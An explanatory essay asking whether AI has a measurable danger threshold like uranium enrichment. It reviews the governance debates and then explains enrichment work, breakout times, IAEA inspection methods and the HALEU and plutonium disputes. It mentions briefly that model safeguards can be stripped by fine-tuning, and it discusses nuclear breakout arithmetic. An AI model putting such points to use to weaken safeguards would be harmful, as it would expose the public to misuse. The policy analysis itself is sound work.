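# Is there an AI equivalent of the line between reactor-grade and weapons-grade uranium?

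## What the comparison with uranium asks of AI

Uranium can fuel a power station or a bomb, depending on its percentage of the isotope U-235, which is low in the fuel of most power reactors and about 90% or more in weapons-grade uranium. Enrichment means both this percentage and the process that raises it. Because inspectors can measure enrichment, governments have built much of nuclear control on it. A country may run reactors on low-enriched fuel, and other countries can check whether it has enriched uranium further.

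People who worry about artificial intelligence (AI) would like a similar line for it. A model that drafts letters and writes software for ordinary customers may also help an attacker break into a power grid or work on a pathogen. If some measurable property of a model marked the point where it becomes dangerous, governments could leave the models below that point alone and guard the ones above it. Researchers disagree about whether such a property exists, partly because they mean different things by "dangerous".

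Heads of AI companies have encouraged the nuclear comparison. In *Can nuclear history serve as a laboratory*, the historian Röhrlich recalls that Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, told the US Senate in May 2023 that the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites, was a precedent for regulating technology. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, has come closer to comparing models with uranium itself, though his own wording is more guarded than the version in circulation. That version comes from a September 2026 article in the US journal Foreign Affairs, which argues that nuclear history offers no ready template for AI. The news site Minval carried the article in Russian, and Digi24's *„Norocul se poate epuiza”* summarised it in Romanian. In both, Amodei describes the most powerful AI models as nuclear materials that someone could turn into weapons, and the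 two texts agree so closely that the wording probably comes from the English article.

The phrase comes from Amodei's essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, published on 10 June 2026 (Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington's Missing AI Safety Playbook* confirms the date). He wrote that a time may come, "perhaps relatively soon", when the strongest systems "look less like airplanes or automobiles and more like weaponizable nuclear materials". He meant that they would threaten humanity, whereas he sees a threat to public safety now. For now, he thought the best analogy was cars, aircraft and drugs, and he asked for a regulator modelled on the US Federal Aviation Administration, with the power to block models that fail its tests. So the Foreign Affairs article, at least in translation, turns his conditional forecast into a description. Elsewhere in the essay he likens AI to nuclear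 weapons with less reserve, but that passage is about the balance of power between countries. He never names a measurement that would show when models had become more like bomb material than aircraft.

### Models, weights and safeguards

The models at issue are mostly frontier models, meaning general-purpose models among the most capable of their time. Their generality is important because the same model will discuss contract law, fix a program and explain a chemical reaction. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) adopts a definition of frontier models as highly capable models that could have abilities dangerous enough to put public safety at severe risk. This definition is awkward for anyone looking for a line, because it already includes the potential for danger that a measurement would have to establish.

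Developers train a model by having computers repeatedly adjust a very large set of numbers, called weights, until the model's answers improve. Anyone with a copy of the weights can run the model and alter it. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used in training, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). It is perhaps the easiest property of a model to measure, and many proposals rely on it. Amodei would require developers to submit every model above a compute threshold to qualified outside testers, who would examine four risks: cyberattack, biological weapons, loss of human control, and the automation of AI research that could speed up the other three. The threshold would be used only to select models for testing, and the testers would judge which ones are dangerous.

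Some developers release open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. Others keep the weights on their own servers and let customers send requests over the internet. These companies can refuse a request, watch for suspicious patterns or close an account, but they can do none of this once strangers have the file. Hatz cites Sastry and colleagues' observation that the release of trained weights has no direct nuclear parallel. Unlike a stolen kilogram of uranium, a published file can be copied as many times as people like. Klyman and Piliero (2024), in *AI and the A-bomb*, note that many models just one generation behind the best are already free to download. Commercial incentives favor wide access even to closed models. Gibbons, writing in War on the Rocks in September 2026, contrasts the military custody of nuclear weapons with a business that depends on rapid and wide distribution.

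A safeguard is anything a developer adds to a model or its service to stop harmful use, such as trained refusals, filters, monitoring or checks on the user's identity. Klyman and Piliero point out that common safeguards are cheap to remove by fine-tuning, which here means training the finished model a little further on dangerous material. They infer that even companies that do not release their models openly can give governments few assurances. This inference is weaker than the observation behind it, because fine-tuning requires either the weights or a company willing to sell fine-tuning as a service, and the company can decline or inspect what its customers train on. If someone stole the weights, the argument would apply in full.

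A capability threshold is a stated level of dangerous ability at which a developer or a government requires extra protection. Amodei said at the Council on Foreign Relations that Anthropic measures categories of risk as its models grow and must adopt stricter security and deployment measures as the models reach set thresholds. For a hazard such as biological weapons, the quantity of interest is usually uplift, which is how much better people do at a harmful task with the model than with the tools they already had.

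Uplift is the help a model gives beyond what people can already get without it, so it depends as much on that baseline as on the model. Someone with a library and a search engine already has a good deal of help. In AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025), the policy researchers Horowitz and Kahn make a similar argument, observing that more physics PhDs also make it easier for a country to acquire weapons of mass destruction, yet nobody regulates advanced degrees as weapons. In June 2025, they were uncertain whether the danger of models teaching unskilled people to make such weapons was real or hypothetical. A year later, Amodei treated the danger from cyberattack as proven and wrote that biological risks "may soon follow".

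### Mass harm and military use

Discussions of "dangerous" AI often treat two lines as one. A mass-harm line would separate models that can help someone kill or injure very large numbers of people, or wreck the systems they depend on, from models that cannot. A civil–military line would separate civilian use from use by armed forces. With uranium, one enrichment percentage marks both lines fairly well because the bomb is both the mass harm and the military use, but with AI, mass harm and military use don't coincide in this way.

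There is already some precedent for the mass-harm line. On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced that it was restricting public access to Claude Mythos Preview, then its most advanced model. Herzog, Berke and colleagues (2026), in *AI Is Changing Biological and Nuclear Risks; Governance Must Change Accordingly*, attribute the restriction to the model's ability to discover and exploit previously unknown security vulnerabilities. Anthropic was responding to what the model could do for any user, military or civilian.

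Armed forces use AI for work that a mass-harm line would not catch. Foreign Affairs reports that in December 2025 the US defence department unveiled GenAI.mil, a platform of AI tools for its employees. Anthropic, which sells the general-purpose Claude models, also had a contract with the department. According to Gibbons in War on the Rocks, it lost the contract because it resisted uses of its models connected with lethal autonomous weapons and surveillance. The department then labelled the company a "supply chain risk", which the courts have found unlawful. The Anthropic case is the more informative of the two because, by Gibbons's account, a military customer and a supplier of general-purpose models disagreed about permitted uses, rather than about whether the model was above some level of ability.

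A third case is intelligence work. ThinkTankWeekly's *The Fog of AI* (2026), a summary of another Foreign Affairs article, reports that militaries already use AI models to analyse satellite imagery and assess what adversaries can do, as a basis for recommendations about forces. This case counts for less here because an army may well read satellite pictures with a specialised system that has little in common with a chatbot. Horowitz and Kahn suggest in AI Frontiers that open models that trail the best closed ones may prove good enough for most core military functions, including intelligence, predictive maintenance and logistics. If so, a limit on the strongest models would not affect most military use.

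An army that uses an ordinary model to schedule repairs or summarise reports gains real military value, even though the model may be far below any threshold for mass harm. Conversely, a bank might want a model far above the threshold to find security holes in its own network. Amodei imagines future AI as a country of 100 million geniuses in a data centre, of whom 10 million could work on military strategy, 10 million on making drones, and 10 million on general science. The military and civilian workers would be copies of one system, so an inspector could not tell from measuring the system how its owner had divided them up.

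A government that wants a civil–military line for AI therefore has to draw it with contracts and laws about who uses AI and for what. Anyone looking for an AI counterpart to enrichment is, in practice, looking for the mass-harm line.

### The dispute over the comparison

Klyman and Piliero think the search for such a line is misguided. They grant one similarity, that bombs and large models both depend on scarce physical inputs, but argue that nuclear controls had an advantage AI controls lack, because a nuclear power station can run without bomb-grade enrichment and without extracting plutonium from spent fuel. This has allowed the United States to make energy agreements with nearly 50 countries, in which the partner receives fuel for light-water reactors and agrees not to enrich uranium. For AI, they write, "no narrow capability or 'mode'" distinguishes peaceful systems. A system that helps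 chemists synthesise new drugs could help a terrorist make a neurotoxin, and one that writes a firm's mass emails could as easily produce disinformation.

Their examples show that one ability can serve both peaceful and dangerous ends, but it is less clear whether this rules out a line. A line requires only that most peaceful users can do without what lies on the dangerous side, as most reactor operators can do without bomb-grade uranium. Medicinal chemists may need the dual-use chemistry, but most users of a general-purpose model are not medicinal chemists. Klyman and Piliero's argument is therefore strong for abilities used throughout ordinary work, such as writing persuasive emails, and weaker for abilities that few customers use.

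Events since 2024 partly support Klyman and Piliero's claim and partly count against it. When Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview, it singled out a fairly narrow ability, which is more than their claim would lead one to expect. Yet Gibbons explains that a Mythos model was first shared with a limited group so that trusted parties could patch weaknesses, and finding a weakness to patch it takes much the same skill as finding one to break in. Anthropic could identify the worrying ability but could not separate its peaceful uses from its harmful ones by looking at the model, so it chose which users to give access to.

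Klyman and Piliero would rather have governments restrain conduct. They cite the 2015 pledge by Presidents Obama and Xi not to steal intellectual property through cyber operations, and the US–Soviet Incidents at Sea Agreement, which regulates how ships operate rather than the ships themselves. Such rules don't require drawing a line through the technology. But they bind states, so they would do little to stop a small group that has downloaded a model.

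Horowitz and Kahn raise a different objection, about what a state gains. They argue in AI Frontiers that having the bomb is binary, because even the oldest and crudest nuclear weapon changes a country's position in the world. They point to the then-recent Israeli and US strikes on the Iranian nuclear sites at Natanz and Fordow as a sign of how much other states will do to prevent a first weapon. They class AI with machine guns, combustion engines and electricity, whose value rises with performance. They allow one exception for superintelligence, a hypothetical AI far beyond human ability, which might give whoever built it a lasting advantage and so make the value of AI binary too. But they call the concept ambiguous and unproven, and note that AI short of it already has strategic value.

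This is a good argument against treating an AI model as a bomb, but it is weaker against the comparison with uranium, because enrichment is also continuous. Uranium doesn't change suddenly when it passes a legal limit, but governments had reason to set limits anyway, since the work still needed to reach bomb material shrinks as enrichment rises. An AI counterpart would likewise need only a scale on which danger rises steeply enough at some point to make a limit worthwhile. Horowitz and Kahn are also writing about states, which can benefit from every small improvement. A few people without laboratory training could go abruptly from failing to succeeding even if the models had improved gradually. Even between states, Amodei expects differences of degree to become decisive. He suggests that a country three years behind in powerful AI could resemble medieval swordsmen facing Second World War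 Marines.

Without naming Klyman and Piliero, Röhrlich, a historian of the IAEA, questions whether nuclear technology has the hard lines between peaceful and dangerous uses that AI is said to lack. She argues that most proliferation crises centred on disagreements over where the line was. Thresholds between harmful and beneficial uses result from political, legal and technical negotiation, not from the technology alone, and states adopted the instruments they were willing to agree on, which were not always the most reliable. The founders of the nuclear order also had no clearer view of their technology's future than policymakers now have of AI's, and they needed more than a decade after 1945 to set up an international authority.

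If she is right, nobody can dismiss an AI line merely because no such line exists in nature. But her reply doesn't solve the harder half of the problem, which is measurement. Two governments that disagreed about what a country meant to do with its uranium could still take a sample and agree on the percentage of uranium-235. Negotiators on AI would need a measurement that both sides trusted before they could usefully argue about where to set the limit.

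For her review, Hatz searched academic databases and policy publications for work that draws lessons for AI governance from nuclear history, and ended with 43 pieces. Many of them list the familiar differences: AI is software, private firms lead its development, and no shared experience like Hiroshima has produced agreement about the risk. Hatz finds that the comparison is still useful to their writers in three ways that do not depend on close similarity. First, it supplies concepts. For example, Hendrycks and colleagues rework mutual assured destruction into "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", a standoff in which rivals deter each other by threatening AI infrastructure. Second, it provides warnings about what fails. Third, it makes ambitious proposals easier to discuss, since serious people in the 1940s proposed handing dangerous nuclear activities to an international body.

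Her method somewhat favours this conclusion. She excluded work that discusses the analogy without engaging closely with a nuclear case, and work that makes no recommendations for AI, so her sample leans towards authors who already considered nuclear history useful. The lessons can still be right, and one of the warnings applies directly to anyone who would draw a line. The Baruch Plan, the American proposal of 1946 for international control of atomic energy, failed in part because the Soviet Union saw it as an attempt to preserve the American lead. A limit on AI set just above what one country's companies already sell would raise the same suspicion.

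Two works in the review address what a usable line would look like. Scharre and Lamberth look for specific, well-defined military AI capabilities that rival states would both want to limit and could verify, which is a much narrower aim than sorting all AI into safe and dangerous. Hickey draws on the treaty that limited American and Soviet intermediate-range missiles to argue that verification depends on "distinguishability", the technical means of telling civilian systems from military ones, or permitted systems from restricted ones, and advises increasing it. On this view, developers could build permitted AI models so that an outsider can tell them from restricted ones, rather than waiting for a natural boundary to emerge.

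## How enrichment separates reactor fuel from bomb material

Outsiders can tell permitted uranium from restricted uranium because the difference lies in the atoms. The IAEA's *Safeguards Glossary* (2022) defines isotopes as atoms of one element with the same number of protons but different numbers of neutrons. Every uranium atom has 92 protons, but U-235 has 143 neutrons and U-238 has 146. Mined uranium is about 0.7% U-235 and 99.3% U-238, with a trace of U-234.

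Uranium's two main isotopes, U-235 and U-238, have the same chemical properties, so chemical reactions will not separate them, according to NTI, a US non-profit that works on nuclear risks. Enrichment plants use their small difference in mass instead. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation describes the usual method, in which a centrifuge spins at enormous speed and the heavier U-238 moves to the outside. The plant removes it, leaving uranium slightly richer in U-235. Because the gain from each centrifuge is so small, operators connect many of them in a cascade, each feeding the next. The plant ends up with a richer product and a larger quantity of waste, called tails, which has a lower proportion of U-235 than the original uranium.

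Most power reactors need fuel enriched to 3–5% U-235. The IAEA defines uranium below 20% as low-enriched (LEU) and uranium at 20% or above as highly enriched (HEU). Weapons-grade uranium is typically enriched to 90% or more, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Fissile Materials Basics*. NTI notes that the same enrichment technology can make either LEU or HEU, so an inspector who sees a centrifuge learns little about what its owner means to produce.

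### Why reactor fuel cannot explode

When a neutron splits a uranium nucleus, the nucleus releases energy and several new neutrons, which may split other nuclei. This chain reaction continues only if each split causes, on average, at least one more. According to the National Academies, a nuclear explosion requires a chain reaction driven by fast neutrons. A neutron doesn't contribute to that reaction if it escapes from the material, if an atom absorbs it without splitting, or if it slows down before splitting a nucleus.

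Slow and fast neutrons can both split U-235, but slow neutrons almost never split U-238. A fast neutron may split U-238, but the Belfer Center's *The Iran War* explains that U-238 can't sustain a chain reaction by itself because it absorbs too many fast neutrons without splitting.

Most power reactors slow their neutrons down, usually with water. Slow neutrons split U-235 readily, so a few per cent of it is enough to run a power station. An explosion relies on fast neutrons, and in fuel at 4% there are 24 atoms of U-238 for every atom of U-235. The U-238 absorbs too many neutrons for a fast chain reaction to sustain itself. A bigger lump loses a smaller share of its neutrons through the surface, but the proportion of U-238 stays the same, so no quantity of uranium at this enrichment will sustain a fast chain reaction.

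The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation explains more simply that a weapon needs more material as enrichment goes down, until the amount becomes impractical. That is a fair description of the middle of the scale. NTI estimates that a first-generation weapon would need about 25 kg of weapons-grade uranium, and that an explosive made from 20% enriched uranium would need more than 200 kg. Towards the bottom of the scale, though, the amount of material is no longer the obstacle.

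The physical threshold is therefore real, but it is well below the legal boundary of 20%. Around that boundary, uranium becomes steadily more convenient for a bomb as enrichment increases, and some independent analysts believe that material just under 20% would also work.

### The work of enrichment

Nobody can make a bomb from reactor fuel without enriching it further. The nuclear industry measures the effort of taking uranium from one concentration of U-235 to another in separative work units (SWU). The SWU is not a unit of energy, as SciPython's *Uranium enrichment and the separative work unit (SWU)* points out, and an efficient plant uses less electricity per SWU than an inefficient one. A course note from MIT treats the total cost of an enrichment job as proportional to its separative work.

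Suppose a plant takes in a mass F of uranium (the feed) and turns it into a mass P of product and a mass T of tails. Let f, p and t be the shares of U-235 in each. The separative work S is then

S = P × V(p) + T × V(t) − F × V(f)

where V(x) = (2x − 1) ln(x / (1 − x))

and ln is the natural logarithm. The function V is zero for an even mixture of the two isotopes and grows as a mixture approaches either pure U-235 or pure U-238. So S measures how much better sorted the uranium is when it leaves than when it arrived. With masses in kilograms, S comes out in SWU.

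No uranium is lost in the plant, so the mass of the feed must equal the mass of the product plus the tails, and the same must hold for the U-235 alone, as Energy Education's *Separative work unit* sets out. These two balances give F / P = (p − t) / (f − t), where F and P are the masses of feed and product, and f, p and t are the fractions of U-235 in the feed, product and tails.

Making 1 kg of uranium enriched to 90% U-235 from natural uranium at 0.711%, in a plant that leaves 0.3% in its tails, takes (0.90 − 0.003) / (0.00711 − 0.003), or about 218 kg of feed, of which 217 kg ends up as tails. The values of V are 1.758 for the product, 5.771 for the tails and 4.869 for the feed. Multiplying each by its mass and subtracting the feed term from the sum of the other two gives 1.8 + 1,253.8 − 1,062.6, or about 193 SWU.

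The same sum for uranium that someone has already partly enriched gives much smaller answers:

| Starting material | Amount needed for 1 kg at 90% | Work still to do | Share of the work already done |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural uranium, 0.711% | 218 kg | 193 SWU | none |
| Reactor fuel, 4% | 24 kg | 65 SWU | 66% |
| Uranium at 20% | 4.6 kg | 18.5 SWU | 90% |
| Uranium at 60% | 1.5 kg | 4.5 SWU | 98% |

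Uranium enriched to 4% for ordinary reactor fuel has thus already had about two thirds of the work needed to make it weapons-grade, although 4% looks much closer to 0.7% than to 90%. The percentages mislead because enrichment mostly means removing U-238, and the plant removes most of it early. By the time the uranium reaches 4%, the plant has discarded 194 of the 217 kg it has to discard. The result doesn't depend much on how much U-235 the plant leaves in its waste, known as tails. If the tails contain 0.2% U-235, making the weapons-grade uranium takes 227 SWU from natural uranium and 73 SWU from reactor fuel, so 68% of the work has already been done in making the fuel.

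The enrichment percentage therefore indicates how much work remains to turn permitted uranium into bomb material. Whether that work is prohibitive depends on who has the uranium. A utility with fuel at 4% and no centrifuges cannot do the last third of the work, while a country with a large enrichment plant can do it quickly. This is why the American energy agreements that Klyman and Piliero describe depend on the partner's promise not to enrich. An AI line would need a similar estimate of how much work it takes to turn a permitted model into a dangerous one, and of who could do it.

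### From effort to time

How long governments have to stop a bomb programme depends partly on how much uranium a bomb requires. For planning, the IAEA uses a "significant quantity", the approximate amount of material from which it cannot rule out someone making a nuclear explosive. For HEU, this is 25 kg of U-235, the amount in about 28 kg of uranium at 90% or 125 kg at 20%. For LEU, it is 75 kg of U-235, the amount in nearly 1.9 tonnes of fuel at 4%. A significant quantity of natural uranium is 10 tonnes.

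These figures are less precise than they look. A significant quantity of 4% fuel would yield about 77 kg of 90% enriched uranium, nearly three times the significant quantity for HEU. The IAEA allows for unavoidable losses in processing and manufacture, which may explain some of the gap but hardly all of it. At 20%, though, the IAEA is more cautious than NTI, using 125 kg where NTI estimates over 200 kg. The quantities are best read as working rules for inspectors, not as equally dangerous amounts.

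Breakout time is how long a country would need to produce enough weapons-grade uranium for one bomb after deciding to. It is roughly the remaining separative work divided by the amount the country's centrifuges can do in a year. Suppose a small plant can do 5,000 SWU a year and needs to produce one significant quantity at 90%. It would need about 13 months starting from natural uranium, a little over four months from reactor fuel at 4%, about five weeks from 20% material, and about nine days from 60% material, the level Iran has reached.

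These idealised figures assume that the country has enough starting material, that the centrifuges run without trouble, and that no time is lost rearranging them for a higher enrichment. The figures also vary greatly with the size of the plant. MIT gives the example of a plant with a capacity of a million SWU a year, which by the same arithmetic could do the whole job from natural uranium in two days. An inspector therefore cannot work out a country's breakout time from the percentage of U-235 in its stock alone, because the size of the stock and the number of centrifuges matter as much.

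Weapons-grade uranium still has to be made into metal components before it can be used in a bomb. The IAEA estimates how long a country would need to make these components from different starting materials, and calls this the conversion time. It estimates 7–10 days for highly enriched uranium (HEU) metal and 1–3 weeks for HEU oxide or another pure compound. HEU in used reactor fuel would take 1–3 months, because the country would first have to separate it from highly radioactive waste. Uranium enriched to less than 20% would take 3–12 months, because it also needs further enrichment.

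These estimates assume that the country has already built every facility it needs, tested its processes and made all the non-nuclear parts. They leave out the time to transport the material and assemble the device. The IAEA adopts these assumptions because inspectors cannot assume that a determined government is unprepared. The estimates are also coarse below the line, with natural uranium and uranium at 19% in the same band of 3–12 months, although natural uranium needs about ten times as much further enrichment.

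### How the IAEA applies the line

The Nonproliferation Policy Education Center's *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* quotes IAEA guidance that the time inspectors have to detect missing material should roughly match its conversion time. By that rule, they have weeks at most to notice missing HEU, but may have months to notice missing reactor fuel. A country that keeps to LEU can therefore expect fewer interruptions from inspectors, and the rest of the world gets a longer warning.

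The guidance also accepts longer intervals in countries where the IAEA has concluded that no undeclared nuclear material or activities exist. The IAEA has since gone further by drawing up a separate plan for each country. Its staff work out how that country could obtain bomb material, then decide how often and how thoroughly to inspect. They schedule some visits at random and announce them at short notice, so that operators cannot hide evidence before an inspection they know is coming.

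The IAEA calls this system of checks "safeguards", a word AI companies use for the refusals and filters they add to their models. The system has not always met its goals. The Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, cites IAEA figures for 2000 on 276 sites that held direct-use material, meaning HEU, plutonium and anything else usable in a bomb without further enrichment (FDD 2017). Inspectors fully met their quantity goal at 88% of these sites and their timeliness goal at 85%. The figures are old, but they show that even a well-defined line needs a large inspectorate, which may still fall short.

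Some of the IAEA's rules change sharply at 20% enrichment, but others use a graduated unit called the effective kilogram. For uranium enriched to 1% or more, this is the weight in kilograms multiplied by the square of the enrichment. One effective kilogram is 625 kg of uranium at 4%, 25 kg at 20% or about 1.2 kg at 90%. The IAEA uses this unit to decide, for example, whether a site that regularly handles nuclear material counts as a full facility or a minor location. So a regulator with a good measurement can use a graduated rule for one purpose and a sharp boundary for another.

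### How inspectors measure enrichment

An inspector can often check enrichment without opening the container. Uranium isotopes emit gamma rays at characteristic energies, so a detector that records the rays' energies and intensities shows which isotopes are present and in what proportion. The IAEA notes that fairly simple detectors, such as those made with sodium iodide, are sometimes good enough for uranium.

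For a more precise measurement, inspectors send a small sample to the IAEA's laboratories at Seibersdorf in Austria. A mass spectrometer there turns the atoms into charged particles and separates them by mass, so analysts can compare the amounts of U-235 and U-238 directly. Inspectors also have a portable method for measuring enrichment at the plant, and neither method relies on the operator's word.

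Inspectors can't test everything, so they choose a random sample large enough to give a set chance of catching a theft. If a store has N similar containers, and a thief would have to empty at least D of them to get a significant quantity, the IAEA calculates the number to test as N × (1 − β^(1/D)), where β is the acceptable chance of missing the theft. If a store has 100 containers and a thief would need to empty five, inspectors must test 37 for a 90% chance of picking at least one of the five, or 13 for a 50% chance. A thief who took a little from many containers would be harder to catch, because inspectors would need precise measurements to notice the small amount missing from each.

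Between visits, inspectors rely heavily on seals and cameras. A seal joins the moving parts of a container so that nobody can open it without leaving evidence. Some seals electronically log each opening and protect the record with cryptography. If the seal is intact, inspectors have less need to measure the contents again. If someone has broken it, they remeasure the uranium but don't assume a theft.

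Plants that handle uranium as gas or powder are harder to check than stores of sealed items. The operator takes the stock at the start of a period, adds what came in, and subtracts what went out and what remains. The result is rarely zero, because every measurement has some error and some material sticks to pipes and filters. IAEA statisticians test whether ordinary error could explain the difference, and they usually set the test to raise a false alarm about 1% of the time. In a plant that processes very large amounts of uranium, the normal uncertainty may be large enough to hide a real theft.

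Operators of enrichment plants could also take in declared uranium and secretly enrich it beyond the declared level. For centrifuge plants that declare enrichment of 5% or less, the IAEA has a special arrangement that lets inspectors into the cascade halls at short notice. They look at the equipment, take measurements and samples, and apply or check seals. The arrangement also regulates what inspectors may do inside the halls, to protect the owner's centrifuge technology.

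Inspectors also wipe surfaces in and around the plant with very clean cloths. In the laboratory, analysts can pick out individual particles about a thousandth of a millimetre across and measure the isotopes in each one. If they found a particle enriched to 60% in a plant that had declared 5%, the IAEA would ask the government for an explanation, even if the uranium it came from had left the building long before. The particle would not prove that the owner was building a bomb, and it might have arrived on second-hand equipment.

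## Where the nuclear line is unclear, and what it still achieves

The IAEA defines uranium as highly enriched at 20% U-235 or above, so uranium at 19.75% counts as low-enriched. Many engineers want to fuel new power reactors with uranium at 19.75%, and some physicists think a bomb-maker could use that fuel without enriching it further.

### Fuel just under 20%

The fuel in dispute is high-assay low-enriched uranium (HALEU), which usually means uranium between 10% and 20% U-235. Kemp, Lyman and colleagues (2024) argued in Science that uranium above about 12% could make a practical weapon. By their account, a fast chain reaction becomes possible at around 6%, but a weapon at that level would need a prohibitive amount of material. They estimate that a weapon with several hundred kilograms to a tonne of 19.75% uranium could produce an explosion as large as Hiroshima's or larger.

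They also traced the 20% figure to 1954, when the US Atomic Energy Commission wanted to export research reactors and the weapons laboratory at Los Alamos studied which fuels would be safe to send. The commission concluded that uranium enriched to below 10% could not be used in a weapon in any quantity, but that uranium between 10% and 20% could be if someone had enough of it. It allowed exports up to 20% if the quantities were too small for a weapon, so the original rule limited both enrichment and quantity. The commission's later security rules for American users exempted any amount below 20%, and its successor, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), adopted the same figure in 1979.

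It is unclear why the limit on quantity disappeared, because the details are still secret. Kemp and colleagues point out that HALEU was rare at the time and that one research reactor held too little for a bomb. The commission's advisers also expected the industry to run on plutonium, which would have made HALEU a minor worry.

That industry never developed, and HALEU may soon be common. The US government is funding more than ten reactor designs whose cores would each hold between several hundred and many thousands of kilograms of it. TerraPower's planned Natrium reactor would use fuel enriched to an average of 18.5%, and Oklo's Aurora 19.75%, according to Lyman's figures in Maize's *Nuclear industry, academics duel over HALEU and weapons*. The fuel is still scarce, and GAO, the US Congress's auditor, warns in *Nuclear Fuel* (2026) that supply may not meet near-term demand. Kemp and colleagues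 want governments to settle the question before companies build reactors around the fuel, either by keeping power-reactor fuel below a limit of 10–12% or by guarding larger amounts of HALEU as strictly as bomb material.

The American Nuclear Society (2024), a professional body, replied that research reactors had used HALEU for over 60 years with no evidence of attempted diversion. It also objected to the United States changing an international standard alone. The safety record is real, but it is weak evidence about power reactors, because a single research reactor held too little fuel to be worth diverting. Maize quotes Kemp, Lyman and von Hippel making much the same point in reply.

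Cosgrove and Read (2024), in *On the practicalities of producing a nuclear weapon using high-assay low-enriched uranium*, accept that such a weapon is possible in theory but think Kemp and colleagues exaggerate the danger and ignore the drawbacks of a lower limit. It would make some of the smallest reactors unviable. Fast reactors, which do not slow their neutrons down, need either uranium enriched above 12% or plutonium, so the limit could push their designers towards plutonium, the better bomb material. Kemp and colleagues cite the 1984 testimony of J. Carson Mark, a former head of the Los Alamos division that designed weapons, as confirming that uranium is usable in a bomb down to 10% enrichment. Cosgrove and Read note that Mark said one could imagine it, but called the penalties "quite tremendous" and warned against "blind black and white categorisation".

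The two sides disagree less than their tone suggests. Lyman (2025), in *Development of a Category I Quantity for High-Assay Low-Enriched Uranium*, reports that US national laboratories have described the direct use of HALEU in weapons as impractical but not impossible in published studies. Judging how impractical it is requires secret information, so outsiders cannot settle the matter. In January 2025, Jill Hruby, then head of the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which runs the US weapons programme, said her agency was finalising plans for a National Academies report. According to the NNSA (2025) letter, the type of reactor and the enrichment, quantity and form of the fuel all affect the risk.

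Lyman proposes making the rule depend on quantity again, with the strictest protection for any stock of HALEU containing about 20 kg or more of U-235, which at 19.75% means roughly 100 kg of uranium. Current rules don't require that level of protection for HALEU in any quantity. US regulators may be moving partway towards his position, as a proposed NRC rule would strengthen the protection of HALEU against theft. The Union of Concerned Scientists welcomed that change in *US Nuclear Power Plant Vulnerability to Terrorism Exacerbated by Sweeping Proposed Changes* (June 2026), though it attacked most of the rule.

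### Plutonium and the hope of denaturing

Plutonium also has reactor and weapons grades, but they do not mark a comparable line. It forms in reactors when U-238 absorbs neutrons. Bomb-makers prefer the isotope plutonium-239, but the longer fuel stays in a reactor, the more of the other plutonium isotopes build up. In American usage, weapons-grade plutonium is typically about 93% plutonium-239 and reactor-grade plutonium is below 80%. Yet the US Department of Energy's *Reactor-Grade and Weapons-Grade Plutonium in Nuclear Explosives* (1997) says that unsophisticated builders and advanced nuclear states alike can use any grade in weapons. International rules require the same safeguards for all plutonium unless more than 80% of it is plutonium-238, which gives off too much heat for a stable weapon.

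The department's fact sheet *Additional Information Concerning Underground Nuclear Weapon Test of Reactor-Grade Plutonium* also confirms that the United States successfully exploded a device made with reactor-grade plutonium in 1962, with a yield below 20 kilotons. Jones (2013) adds that the plutonium came from Britain and that the government has released few other facts, which is partly why people still argue about the test. The 1997 assessment doesn't depend on this test, however.

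Even so, every state that has built plutonium weapons chose to make weapons-grade material for them. In the 1980s, the United States considered spending billions of dollars on a plant to upgrade reactor-grade plutonium. The grades are therefore some guide to what a well-funded government prefers, but much less of a guide to what a group would do if it could obtain only reactor-grade plutonium. The main obstacle for such a group is getting plutonium out of highly radioactive spent fuel, which requires a reprocessing plant, so the useful line for plutonium is reprocessing rather than a percentage.

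Planners had once hoped for more. In March 1946, the US State Department published *Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy*, better known as *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report*. A board of consultants led by David Lilienthal wrote it for a committee under Dean Acheson. The report proposed that an international authority carry out all dangerous nuclear work and leave safe work to countries and companies. It classed an activity as dangerous if it helped solve any of three problems: obtaining the raw materials, producing enough plutonium or U-235, and making these into weapons.

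The board relied partly on "denaturing" to lengthen the list of safe activities. This meant mixing bomb material with another isotope of the same element, so that it would still work in a reactor but not in a bomb. A bomb-maker would need a separation plant to undo the mixing. The board estimated that a country that diverted the fuel of one such power reactor might need two or three years to make a few weapons.

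Time magazine called denaturing the "heart & soul" of the report. General Leslie Groves, who had run the wartime bomb project, then gathered a group of its leading scientists to correct the public's impression. They included Hans Bethe, Glenn Seaborg and Robert Oppenheimer, who had also sat on Lilienthal's board. The Department of State (1946) released their statement on 9 April, less than two weeks after the report.

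The scientists said that denaturing alone could not provide adequate safety, and pointed out that the report had never claimed it could. For some materials, it would only make the weapon much less effective. They thought it would take one to three years to build separation plants, which could reverse denaturing, and process enough material for a significant number of bombs. A country that already had the plants would need only some months, so it was unwise to count on even one year without assurance that no such plants existed.

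Neither the authority nor its monopoly came about, but uranium is still denatured. U-238 is the denaturant, and low-enriched fuel is in effect denatured U-235. NNSA's *DNN Sentinel* (2026) describes how the agency dilutes surplus HEU to HALEU for industry. A country with enrichment plants can reverse the dilution. The wartime plants at Oak Ridge were enormous and used vast amounts of power. Lilienthal's board thought this would probably always be true of enrichment plants, but added that it was "not a law of nature". Centrifuges have since made the plants far smaller and reduced their electricity use.

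The hope that plutonium could be denatured, or made unusable in weapons, failed. Jones (2018), in *Reactor-Grade Plutonium and Nuclear Weapons*, treats the belief that reactor-grade plutonium is useless for weapons as a long-standing myth. Researchers have tried to revive denaturing by adding plutonium-238, which gives off heat. Heising-Goodman (1980), in *An Evaluation of the Plutonium Denaturing Concept as an Effective Safeguards Method*, studied how much would be needed, and Kessler (2007) argued that 6–8% would make reactor plutonium unsuitable for an explosive. The Department of Energy had already taken a much stricter view. It made an exception only for nearly pure plutonium-238 and considered the heat from other mixtures manageable.

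### Peaceful and naval reactors above the line

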